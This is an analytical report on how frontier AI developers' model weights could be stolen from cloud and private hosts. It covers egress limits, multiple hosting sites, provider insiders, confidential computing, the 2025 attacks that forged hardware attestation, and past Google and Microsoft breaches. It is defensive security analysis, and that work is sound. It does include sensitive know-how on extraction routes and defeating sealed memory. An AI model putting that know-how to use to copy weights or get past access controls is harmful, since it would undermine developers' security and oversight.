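Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and outgoing data is limited to 100 megabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a thief would have to move 16 trillion bits, which would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch that to more than 18 days.

A limit of this size need not interfere much with serving customers, because text is tiny compared with weights. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 megabits per second could carry about three million tokens a second, ignoring overheads. Research is harder to fit under the limit because training snapshots and finished models sometimes have to move between sites. Those transfers need an exemption, which a thief could try to use.

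Sending the weights would take less than 44 hours if the thief could compress them first. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model usually works nearly as well with its weights rounded to four bits. The file would then be half a terabyte and take about 11 hours to send. Rounding the weights requires computing power inside the protected system as well as access to the weights, so it adds another chance to catch the thief.

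Most of the benefit of an egress limit depends on how quickly someone notices the theft. In the 117 days between Thompson's copying and the email to Capital One, a connection limited to 100 megabits per second could have carried about 126 terabytes, enough for 63 copies of the model. The limit would have to be about 1.6 megabits per second for one copy to take that long. An egress limit is useful only if an alarm goes off and someone cuts the connection within hours, so the staff who respond to alerts matter as much as the limit.

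In 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary. It expected eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its monitoring before the limits were tight.

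The host affects how well the limit works. On a cloud, a developer can restrict traffic leaving its own machines, but someone with stolen credentials may be able to download files directly from the provider's storage service. The developer therefore also needs a storage policy that accepts requests only from approved networks. Neither measure necessarily stops an attacker who controls the provider's systems. In its own building, the developer can enforce the limit with equipment on the cables that leave the site. The servers that hold the weights can't control that equipment. This is an advantage of owning the building, although someone who carries out a disk bypasses the limit in either place.

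### How much of the risk hosting can change

Nobody has published a breakdown of weight-theft risk by route, so any figure is a guess. For ordinary criminals attacking a careful developer on a well-run hyperscaler, it seems reasonable to guess that a quarter of the risk comes through the host. Stolen logins and careless permissions are common and easy to exploit, while breaking a hyperscaler's isolation usually takes skills that these attackers lack.

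On that guess, the developer's side accounts for three units of risk and the host's side for one, which makes a total of four if the risks are small enough to add together. A host twice as safe would lower the total to 3.5, a fall of one eighth, and even a perfect host could lower it only to 3. But a host ten times as dangerous would raise it to 13, more than three times the original level. Choosing a host is therefore mostly a matter of avoiding a bad one. The weaknesses that SemiAnalysis found at some AI-focused clouds could easily outweigh everything a developer does well. The difference between two good hosts matters less than whether the developer has set its own permissions correctly.

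The share is probably larger for intelligence services, which have the resources to attack hardware and control planes. They can also bribe or threaten the developer's staff, and may prefer to if that takes fewer resources.

The choice of host also affects the developer's own security indirectly, by taking up its security staff's time. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs. These staff have to configure another permission system for each extra cloud, and Anthropic expects their work to get harder as it adds capacity from providers with uneven security. If the developer runs its own data centre, they have to supervise guards, firmware and repairs. If this work delays a review of who can read the weights, theft could become easier even when the developer changed hosts to improve security.

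## More copies in more places

Keeping copies of the weights in many places protects the developer against losing them, but it gives a thief more places to try.

### How serving customers multiplies copies

A group of chips that holds one complete copy of the weights can serve only so many users at once. When demand exceeds that limit, the developer loads more copies onto more groups of chips. The chips can't fetch weights from another site as needed, because they read through much of the model for every token they produce, and a long-distance connection is far too slow for that.

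A developer with gigawatts of capacity probably runs thousands of copies of its main model. An AI server with eight chips draws about 15 kilowatts, including cooling. If every server held one copy, a 100-megawatt site devoted to a single model would hold more than 6,000 copies. Developers sometimes spread a copy over more chips to serve users more cheaply. At 72 chips per copy, the same site would hold about 740.

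Stored files add to the number of copies. RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. Researchers also make copies to work on. Even at SL2, RAND accepts that a developer may have copies it doesn't track, provided the developer either prevents copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches its network for them.

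Variants of a model add to the number of copies that could be stolen. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Claude Gov, a version trained to refuse fewer national-security requests, which runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. A variant is about as useful to a thief as the original, and one that refuses less may be more useful.

### What region lists reveal

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, each a cluster of data centres in one part of the world, and publish lists of the regions where customers can use each model. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from these lists that Claude's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres (*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, 2025). This is probably right, but nobody can tell from the lists how many data centres hold the weights.

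Claude Fable 5, which went on sale in June 2026, is one example. On 1 July, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod ran Amazon's listing command region by region and found the model active in five regions: Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Its earlier check had found the model in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, but Stockholm was not among the later five. The three American regions almost certainly held copies, because Amazon's routing for the United States could send a request to any of them.

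A cloud region can be listed as offering a model without holding a copy of its weights. In February 2026, Amazon announced that customers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain could use Claude Opus 4.6 and several other Claude models. According to Provenance Brief's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic's Claude models* (2026), they would do so through a service that passes requests between regions. Chips on another continent can therefore process a request from Bahrain.

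The technical pages don't settle the matter either. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives customers two kinds of connection to the models it hosts. AWS lists regional addresses for both kinds for Fable 5, but for the next version, its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists regional addresses for one kind and only American or worldwide routing for the other. That might mean that Fable 5.1 runs at fewer sites, or only that Amazon wants to be able to send requests wherever it has spare chips.

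Region counts can also understate the number of sites. An Amazon region contains at least three physically separate groups of data centres, and any one data centre might hold a single copy or thousands. A model sold through a cloud may also run outside it. AWS sells Fable 5 through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, but describes only Bedrock as keeping customers' data within AWS infrastructure (AWS, 2026). Some requests made through Claude Platform on AWS may therefore go to machines elsewhere.

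Anthropic's February report lists the services that offered Opus 4.6, then its best model, as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and Anthropic's direct service. It doesn't list regions or sites. An outsider can therefore count the main providers fairly reliably, but not the buildings or the copies. Of these three counts, the number of providers matters most for theft.

### Another machine, another site, another provider

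Loading one more copy onto a server in the same data hall adds very little risk. The same guards, administrators, software and keys protect it, so an attacker who can get past them could already have taken an existing copy. The extra risk comes mostly from oversights. If one server in a thousand misses a security update, a site with 6,000 servers has about six vulnerable ones, while a site with ten probably has none.

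Storing the weights at a second site adds physical ways to steal them. The site has its own doors, guards, repair technicians and network cables, and its own failed disks to destroy. If it is in another country, that country's government may be able to order the operator to hand over equipment, or send police to take it. Most remote attacks don't get easier, because the provider runs the same software and the same permission system at both sites.

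A second provider adds all of this plus a separate control plane, with its own key-management service, permission system and administrators. An attacker who finds no way through Amazon's control plane can try Google's, which was written by different engineers and has different flaws. An attacker who gets through any one provider's defenses can steal the model, even if the other providers keep every attacker out.

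### The advice to centralise, and Anthropic's expansion

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems that they monitor and control access to. It calls this critical even at SL2, because many other protections depend on it. For example, a developer can't log every use of the weights if it doesn't know where all the copies are.

The stricter rules at SL3 keep the weights in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Researchers cannot make another copy without approval. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve any copy in a new data centre. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the developer records each one.

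RAND does not say how many locations count as a small number, so its advice doesn't rule out using three clouds. But it also says that, at SL3, no third-party service should have access to the weights. That is hard to reconcile with Bedrock, where Amazon runs the software that serves the model.

SL3 also requires any cloud network that stores weights to be dedicated to sensitive data. RAND gives the example of AWS GovCloud, the separate cloud that Amazon runs for American government work, and specifically excludes standard AWS. AWS began offering Fable 5.1 on GovCloud in September 2026 (AWS, 2026). This may reassure government customers about their own data, but it does little to protect the weights while the same model runs on standard AWS. RAND warns that an additional, less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

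Anthropic has been adding hosts. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is unevenly mature, which gives attackers more points to try. It also wrote that it expects weight security to get harder because more capable models help attackers faster than defences mature, and because theft becomes more attractive as the company blocks easier ways of exploiting its models, such as distillation.

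Anthropic's point that some cloud providers are less secure than others is good evidence, because Anthropic has to review these companies' security before giving them its weights and has a commercial interest in sounding reassuring about them. However, it doesn't name the weaker providers or estimate the added risk.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka that the company applies the same standard of protection in every environment where it deploys its models. A common standard should prevent careless differences in how Anthropic configures each cloud, but it can't make every provider's control plane equally secure.

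### Adding up the risk

A simple formula shows how these risks combine. Let d be the chance that, within a year, someone steals the weights through a route that the developer has to defend wherever it hosts them, such as a bribed employee. Let c₁, c₂ and so on, up to cₖ, be the chances of theft through each of k hosts. The chance of avoiding theft through the developer's routes is 1 − d, and the chance of avoiding it through the first host is 1 − c₁. If the risks are independent, multiplying all these terms gives the chance of a year with no theft at all. Subtracting that from 1 gives the total risk:

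total risk = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₖ)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that d is 3%, that the developer's own data centre adds a 4% risk, and that each hyperscaler adds 1%. The 3% and 1% match the earlier guess that a quarter of a careful developer's risk comes through a well-run hyperscaler.

| Where the weights are | Calculation | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
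| Own data centre | 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 | 6.9% |
| One hyperscaler | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 | 4.0% |
| Three hyperscalers | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99³ | 5.9% |
| Four hyperscalers | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99⁴ | 6.8% |
| Five hyperscalers | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99⁵ | 7.8% |
| Two hyperscalers and one host with a 4% risk | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99² × 0.96 | 8.7% |
| Three hyperscalers and own data centre | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99³ × 0.96 | 9.6% |

On these numbers, hosting the weights with one hyperscaler is clearly the safest choice. Using three loses about two-thirds of that advantage over the developer's own building, and using five loses all of it.

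Replacing one of three hyperscalers with a host that has a 4% risk of theft, perhaps a poorly run AI-focused cloud, raises the overall risk more than going from one hyperscaler to three. A developer that already uses several clouds should therefore worry more about the quality of the next host than about the number of hosts.

The last row is closest to what Anthropic is doing, since the company is opening its own sites while still selling Claude through three clouds. A private data centre lowers the risk of theft only if it replaces another host. If the model also stays on the clouds, the data centre adds another place to steal the weights from, however well it is guarded.

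Habryka argues that weights can be at most as secure as the companies that host them. Under the formula, weights held by several hosts are even less safe than they would be at the least secure host alone, because each of the others adds some risk.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The comparison depends mainly on the ratio between the risk at the developer's own site and the risk at a hyperscaler. If those risks are 4% and 1%, the developer can use about four hyperscalers before it loses the advantage. If the risk at its own site were only 2%, the total there would be 4.9%. Two hyperscalers would match that, and three would be worse. Nobody has measured either risk. A hyperscaler's size is a good reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is four to one or three to two.

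The value of d changes the totals but not the ranking, because every row contains the same factor. If d were 10%, the total would be 13.6% for the developer's own site, 10.9% for one hyperscaler and 12.7% for three.

The ranking could change if d depended on the choice of hosts. If the extra work of configuring three clouds raised d from 3% to 4%, three hyperscalers would come to 6.9%, the same as the developer's own data centre. But running a data centre might raise d too.

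The formula treats each provider as a single risk, however many sites it uses. This is reasonable for flaws in the control plane but less so for break-ins. The formula also assumes that the risks at different providers are independent, so it overstates one developer's total risk if the same flaw affects several clouds. However, such a flaw can expose several developers at once.

### Encryption, keys and fewer sites

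Many of these copies are encrypted, but encryption on disk doesn't help on the machines that serve customers, which hold most of the copies. A backup site that holds encrypted files and no keys adds almost nothing to the risk.

A developer can improve on ordinary encryption by keeping the master key in its own hardware, outside the cloud. The provider's storage service then needs the developer's permission to decrypt the file, and the developer has its own record of every request. Someone who breaks into only the storage service gets nothing readable. If this halved the risk at each hyperscaler, to 0.5%, the total for three would fall from 5.9% to 4.4%.

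Controlling the key stops helping once a server has loaded the weights, because withdrawing the key doesn't erase copies already made. On Bedrock, Amazon's software must be able to use the decrypted weights. Confidential computing could protect them there too, because the developer could release the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software in sealed memory. Anthropic has published a report on how to do this, but Habryka noted in 2025 that most of its measures were not yet standard practice in data centres.

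The most practical answer is to keep the strongest models in fewer places. A developer can still sell a model worldwide by routing requests to a few well-defended sites, because text crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second. The main obstacles are a shortage of chips at any one site and some customers' need to keep their data in a particular region, an option AWS advertises for Bedrock.

A model that is not on sale needs even fewer copies. In February 2026, Anthropic had no internal model more capable than Opus 4.6, which three clouds offered. By August it had one called Model 2, which thezvi reports was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and planned only for internal use. If Anthropic kept such a model with one hyperscaler instead of three, the model's risk of theft under the invented numbers would be 4.0% instead of 5.9%.

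Restricting who can use a model doesn't achieve the same thing. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because of its hacking abilities. But according to ai.rud.is, Fable 5, which is on general sale, has the same weights and differs only in its broader filters against dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5 from any of its sites would also have Mythos 5.

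## Provider staff and executives who could reach the weights

Every extra host also adds people the developer doesn't hire and usually doesn't know by name, including those who replace failed parts, guard the doors and maintain the control plane. A provider insider is anyone at the cloud company, from a repair technician to the chief executive, who can reach machines that hold the weights. Insiders have a large advantage over outside hackers, though its size depends on their kind of access.

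### Permission, administration and physical access

A person has permission to read the weights if the storage and key-management services will give their account a decrypted copy. A developer's researchers need this permission, but a host's staff almost never do, because an engineer can repair a storage service without opening the files in it. Amazon Bedrock is a partial exception because Amazon's software needs this permission there, although no employee's account does.

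Administrative access means control over the machine, or over the software underneath the tenant's programs. An engineer who maintains the control plane may lack permission to read any tenant's files but still be able to change the program that checks permissions. Careful providers therefore require a second engineer to approve such changes, and they record every command and grant these powers for a few hours at a time.

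Physical access is the most common kind, since technicians, guards and electricians need to enter the building. A stolen disk holds only encrypted data, so a running server is a better target. But extracting the decrypted weights from its chips takes equipment, skill and time alone with the machine, and each chip holds only part of the model.

### Fifty people or three thousand

Estimates of how many people could steal the weights vary widely, mostly because people count different kinds of access. A definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) led to a public argument about this. The policy defined "sophisticated insider risk" as the risk from an insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic planned robust controls against other insiders but did not yet aim to stop insiders in this group. Someone with no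 permission to read the weights could still fall under the definition, because it depends on access to the systems.

Habryka discussed who counts as an "insider" in November 2025, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* and the discussion below it. Habryka guessed that the definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included staff at the cloud companies. Habryka and others who had read the policy had assumed it covered 50 to 100, because they took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees.

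Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that most of the people who met the definition would be inside the company, and did not believe that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, since a thief would be willing to act without it. Habryka later spoke of hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive, but allowed that it might be only tens.

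Both could be right, since a few dozen people might have permission to read the weights while a few thousand could touch or administer the machines. But all the figures are guesses, and Anthropic has published no count of its own.

The most important number is how many people must cooperate to get the weights out. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would steal them in a given year if they could, and that each person decides independently.

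| People with enough access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 2,500 | 22% | 2.6% |

If any one of 2,500 people could take the weights alone, the host would be a very poor choice. Requiring a second person for every action cuts the risk by a factor of eight, and by more in practice, because the two willing people would have to find each other. This is why large providers divide up duties. A small cloud with 75 staff benefits less from its small size than the table suggests if several employees can each control every machine.

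The calculation breaks down if a manager tells both people to do it, because then they are no longer deciding independently.

### A theft ordered by the host

Habryka's main argument was that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order the company's own corporate espionage team to take Claude's weights. With that backing, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to a server running Claude, either by altering the access logs or by having a new server's traffic sent to a different machine. Habryka argued that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic probably has no cameras of its own in these buildings, and even if it did, it could hardly confirm that they covered the right machines.

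Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the following year.

Jason Clinton replied that cloud sites meet the same standard as Anthropic's other environments, but did not say whether that standard would hold against a host's own executives. When Habryka asked directly, Clinton pointed to the policy update that had put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Karnofsky doubted that cloud providers have teams whose job is to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to agree to such a plan, at least until AI became far more capable. Karnofsky also guessed that people who can log in to the same machines, but have no authorised access to the weights, would find them quite difficult to extract, but was not confident of this and did not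 know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected on X that a company like Microsoft would lose far more if it were caught stealing weights than it could gain from the theft. He said the theft would be a crime, executives could go to prison, and customers would have good reason to leave. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what seemed a smaller gain, and described a situation in which theft might be worth the risk. In his example, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of discovery is 10%.

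The expected gain is then 10% of 30%, or 3% of the company's value. The expected loss is 10% of what discovery would cost. The theft breaks even if discovery would cost 30% of the company's value, and loses money if it would cost more. If discovery would cost half the company's value, for example, the expected loss would be 5% of that value.

A 10% chance that the theft would be discovered looks too low. The espionage team would know about it, and so would the researchers who ran and studied a model that plainly wasn't theirs. Any of them could tell a journalist, a prosecutor or a competitor. With Anthropic alone, Google and Amazon would each risk a contract worth more than $100 billion, and both own shares in the company.

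Habryka therefore seems to have the stronger argument that a host could steal the weights, but the replies are more convincing on whether it would. Even a 6% chance per year looks high, because so many people would have to keep the decision secret. The year has now passed with no public sign of an attempt, but this is weak evidence because Habryka's own figures made it the most likely outcome. Karnofsky's reassurance is weaker now, since it depended on AI not being far more capable than in November 2025, and a leading model is now worth much more to a competitor.

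A host that stole Claude would presumably use it to improve its own products. That would be a serious loss for Anthropic, but Karnofsky's main worry was terrorists getting the model, and a large American company is unlikely to give it to them. An employee who sells a copy is more likely to let it reach terrorists, and employees of cloud companies have stolen secrets before.

### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

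Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (January 2026), Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one young Chinese company and began founding another. Ding told potential investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would make it possible to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

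The files described Google's TPU chips, its systems of graphics processors and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They also covered a network card that Google designed for its AI supercomputers and cloud products.

A jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department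 has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's case shows that an employee of one of the most security-conscious hosts could copy valuable secrets for almost a year and still work there eight months later. It is not evidence that Google's engineers can read Claude's weights, because Ding took Google's own documents and no tenant's data. A more determined thief would probably have done more damage. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In closing arguments, Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

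Weights would be harder to take this way because they are much larger. Two thousand pages, at a high estimate of 100 kilobytes each, come to 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model. An upload of that size blends into an engineer's normal traffic, but 2 terabytes should set off an alarm. The documents about the network card might still help someone else plan an attack on tenant isolation.

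### Microsoft's escorted engineers

Ding abused access that Google had granted him. A cloud customer may also misunderstand who has access, as the US Defense Department did for nearly a decade.

The department requires anyone who handles its more sensitive cloud data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft relies on engineers around the world, so it devised a way round the rule. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, described how it worked in July 2025. An engineer in China filed a ticket offering to fix a problem. A "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud.

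The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a clearance but only preferred technical skills. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers based in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He also said the arrangement provides a recording and a witness, and he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

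Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts and had an internal review process for requests. A former Microsoft vice president said audit logs could alert the company or the government to problems. ProPublica found no proof that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, but said it was difficult to know whether any had. Its sources were more worried about the opportunity for such an attack, since Chinese citizens can hardly refuse a direct request from their security services.

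The Pentagon ended the practice in August 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the programme and a separate investigation into whether it had done any harm, according to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. In December a new law barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's clouds. ProPublica asked the department that month about the progress of the audit and the investigation, but the department did not answer. Microsoft said it had used a similar system of escorts on a cloud for other government customers. According to ProPublica, the Justice Department's antitrust division has used that cloud.

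None of this shows who services the machines that hold OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights at Microsoft. But the Defense Department was a huge customer with a written rule about citizenship and its own approval process, and senior officials still said they hadn't known about the escorts. Microsoft says it disclosed them, but a 2025 security plan obtained by ProPublica mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers. A developer that relies on a contract clause about "protection against insiders" could easily have the same kind of misunderstanding with its host. It would do better to ask who can type commands on the machines, from which countries, and who checks those commands.

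### Machines with no operator login

A provider doesn't have to supervise engineers' commands if it builds machines that accept none. Amazon has described its approach in the most detail. In its Nitro System, separate cards that Amazon designs handle storage, networking and management, and a very small program divides the main processor between tenants. Amazon's engineers have no account on the machine and can send it only a fixed set of requests, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine. None returns the contents of a tenant's memory. Not even the most senior engineer can override these limits for maintenance.

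Amazon commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design, and NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Because the review examined the architecture, it is good evidence that the design makes sense but weaker evidence about any particular machine. Amazon makes a similar promise for Mantle, newer software that serves models on Bedrock.

This is a big improvement on an escort pasting commands. It protects weights well against a bribed support engineer, or an outsider who steals that engineer's password. It protects them less well against Amazon as a company, which writes the software on the Nitro cards and signs the updates. People with the authority to release an update could in principle add a way in, though they would need several colleagues to approve it or fail to notice. A theft that one person could have carried out therefore takes a conspiracy,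 an improvement at least as large as moving from the middle column of the table above to the last one.

An AI-focused cloud that rents out bare-metal servers can achieve something similar by giving its staff no account on the tenant's operating system. But they may still control the firmware, the network cards and the management port that technicians use to restart a server.

### Sealed memory and remote proof

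Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even from the company that controls the machine. The hardware produces evidence of what software is running, so the tenant does not have to rely on the host's description of it.

1. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts whatever leaves the chip for that area, so other programs and the host's administrators see only scrambled data.
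2. As software loads into the sealed area, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The developer's key server, which can be in the developer's own building, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software.
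5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key for the weights over a connection that ends inside the sealed area.

Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation. Habryka worries that a host could redirect a new server's traffic to a different machine. With attestation, that machine would never receive the key, because it could not produce a valid signature for approved software.

In a 2025 paper on confidential inference, written with the security company Pattern Labs, Anthropic worked out how to apply this to its own kind of service. The main difficulty is that the weights have to reach the AI chips, many of which have no sealed mode. For those chips, the paper describes a connection to a protected ordinary processor that releases decrypted data only to approved programs. This keeps administrators out, but the weights are unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, where their protection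 depends on the building's physical security. Habryka reasonably took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet meet all of the paper's recommendations, since a company has little reason to publish a list of protections it already has. This is still an inference, and Anthropic may have arrangements that other customers don't.

The signature is also only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. On an Nvidia processor in Microsoft's data centre, a dishonest host would need to defeat Nvidia's protections. But much of Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which the hosts designed themselves. A signature from a Google chip could protect Claude from Google's technicians, but it can't give Anthropic much assurance that Google itself won't decide to take the weights.

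### What the 2025 hardware attacks showed

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on sealed memory. Battering RAM came from a team including researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, while WireTap and TEE.fail came from teams including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. All three attacks required physical access to the server. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two.

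Together, the attacks defeated protections in server processors from both Intel and AMD. Some exposed data that the processor was supposed to keep sealed. TEE.fail worked on recent servers and recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign their fingerprints. Someone with such a key can forge the proof in step 3, so a developer's key server might send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail also showed that the forgery could extend to Nvidia's AI chips, because the chips' proof is often checked together with the processor's.

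Intel and AMD responded that these products don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description of their terms, but it leaves the weights without a promised defense against the attacks Habryka's espionage team would use. Even RAND's weakest attackers can now afford the equipment, whereas before 2025 one could hope that such attacks needed an expensive laboratory. The only real obstacles left are skill and access to the building, and a host's technicians already have access.

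Confidential hardware is still worth buying. Most people at a host who could reach the weights work remotely and will never touch the server, so the 2025 attacks don't help them. The developer can also send keys only to processors on a list of specific machines in specific buildings, which makes a signing key stolen from any other machine useless. That leaves the small group who can be alone with a listed machine, and the defences against them are locked cages, cameras and a rule that technicians work in pairs.

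### Who controls the machine room

A hyperscaler that hosts the weights employs the guards, owns the cameras and keeps the entry logs. These measures protect against a dishonest technician, probably better than anything a young AI developer could organise, but not against an order from the hyperscaler's own management. A developer that uses several hyperscalers has to trust the management of each one.

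In its own data centre, a developer can hire the guards and watch the cameras itself. The competitor's executive and most of the host's remote administrators then no longer have a way to reach the weights. The developer's own administrators take their place, and there may be too few to divide the duties properly. If another company runs the building from day to day, as at the sites Anthropic leases from partners, that company's technicians still have physical access, and Anthropic should want its own people to supervise them.

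Renting from a smaller company is the hardest case to judge. A neocloud that doesn't develop models has little use for the weights itself, and on bare metal its staff may have less access than a hyperscaler's. But one disgruntled engineer there may hold keys that a hyperscaler would split between teams. SpaceX, by contrast, has a strong motive, since it develops Grok and would gain directly from access to Claude's weights. Google has the same motive. A developer could reasonably keep an unreleased model off both companies' machines.

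## What breaches of the providers show

Attackers have broken into large cloud companies several times, and these breaches test how well a host's size protects its customers. The most important detail in each case is which part of the company the attackers reached. Staff use an office network for mail and documents, while customers' work runs on separate production machines, so an attacker in the office network has not yet reached any weights. But an attacker who can fool the company's identity system, which checks who is logging in and what they may open, can pose as someone with permission to read the weights.

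### The 2009 attack on Google

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered hackers in its corporate network who had got in through a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google announced in January 2010 that the attack came from China and that the hackers had stolen intellectual property. They had also got into two Gmail accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but no messages. Google did not say how long they had been inside its network.

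The hackers targeted more than two dozen companies, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts that investigated major breaches. The review reports that the hackers wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers had written it, and how the companies stored the keys behind login cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. This information is more useful to a thief of weights than a few mailboxes, because someone who can forge logins doesn't need to steal passwords. Google reported no intrusion into customers' machines, but the hackers were collecting the kind of information they would have needed for one.

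Google spent the following years rebuilding its defences. It stopped trusting devices just because they were on the office network and began checking the person and the device at every request, a design it calls BeyondCorp. It gave its staff physical security keys. It also changed its login system to record most of the credentials it issues, so that it can detect forged ones by their lack of a record.

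These measures work well against outsiders with stolen passwords, but they did not stop Linwei Ding, who was an employee. They also took years to put in place. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American and British intelligence agencies had been copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres. Google had not finished encrypting those links. A developer that sends weights between a provider's sites should therefore encrypt them itself.

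### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the identity system issues a token, a piece of data that names the user and carries a digital signature. Other services check the signature instead of asking for a password, so anyone who has the signing key can forge a valid token for any account the key covers.

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had one of these keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to the Chinese government, and Google connected at least one entity tied to the group with the 2009 attack. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Because of a separate mistake in the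 software that checks tokens, Microsoft's mail service for businesses and governments also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

The key and that mistake let the group open essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide. It chose 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

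The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which went off in mid-June. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or compromised a device, and didn't discover until 26 June that the tokens were forged.

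Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key and had confirmed none of them by the time the board reported. It suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, where it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login. The group used the device to capture a token, and had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. The group searched the network for documents about the identity system and how Microsoft manages Azure, its cloud. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group took the key then, and no longer has the logs that might have shown whether it did.

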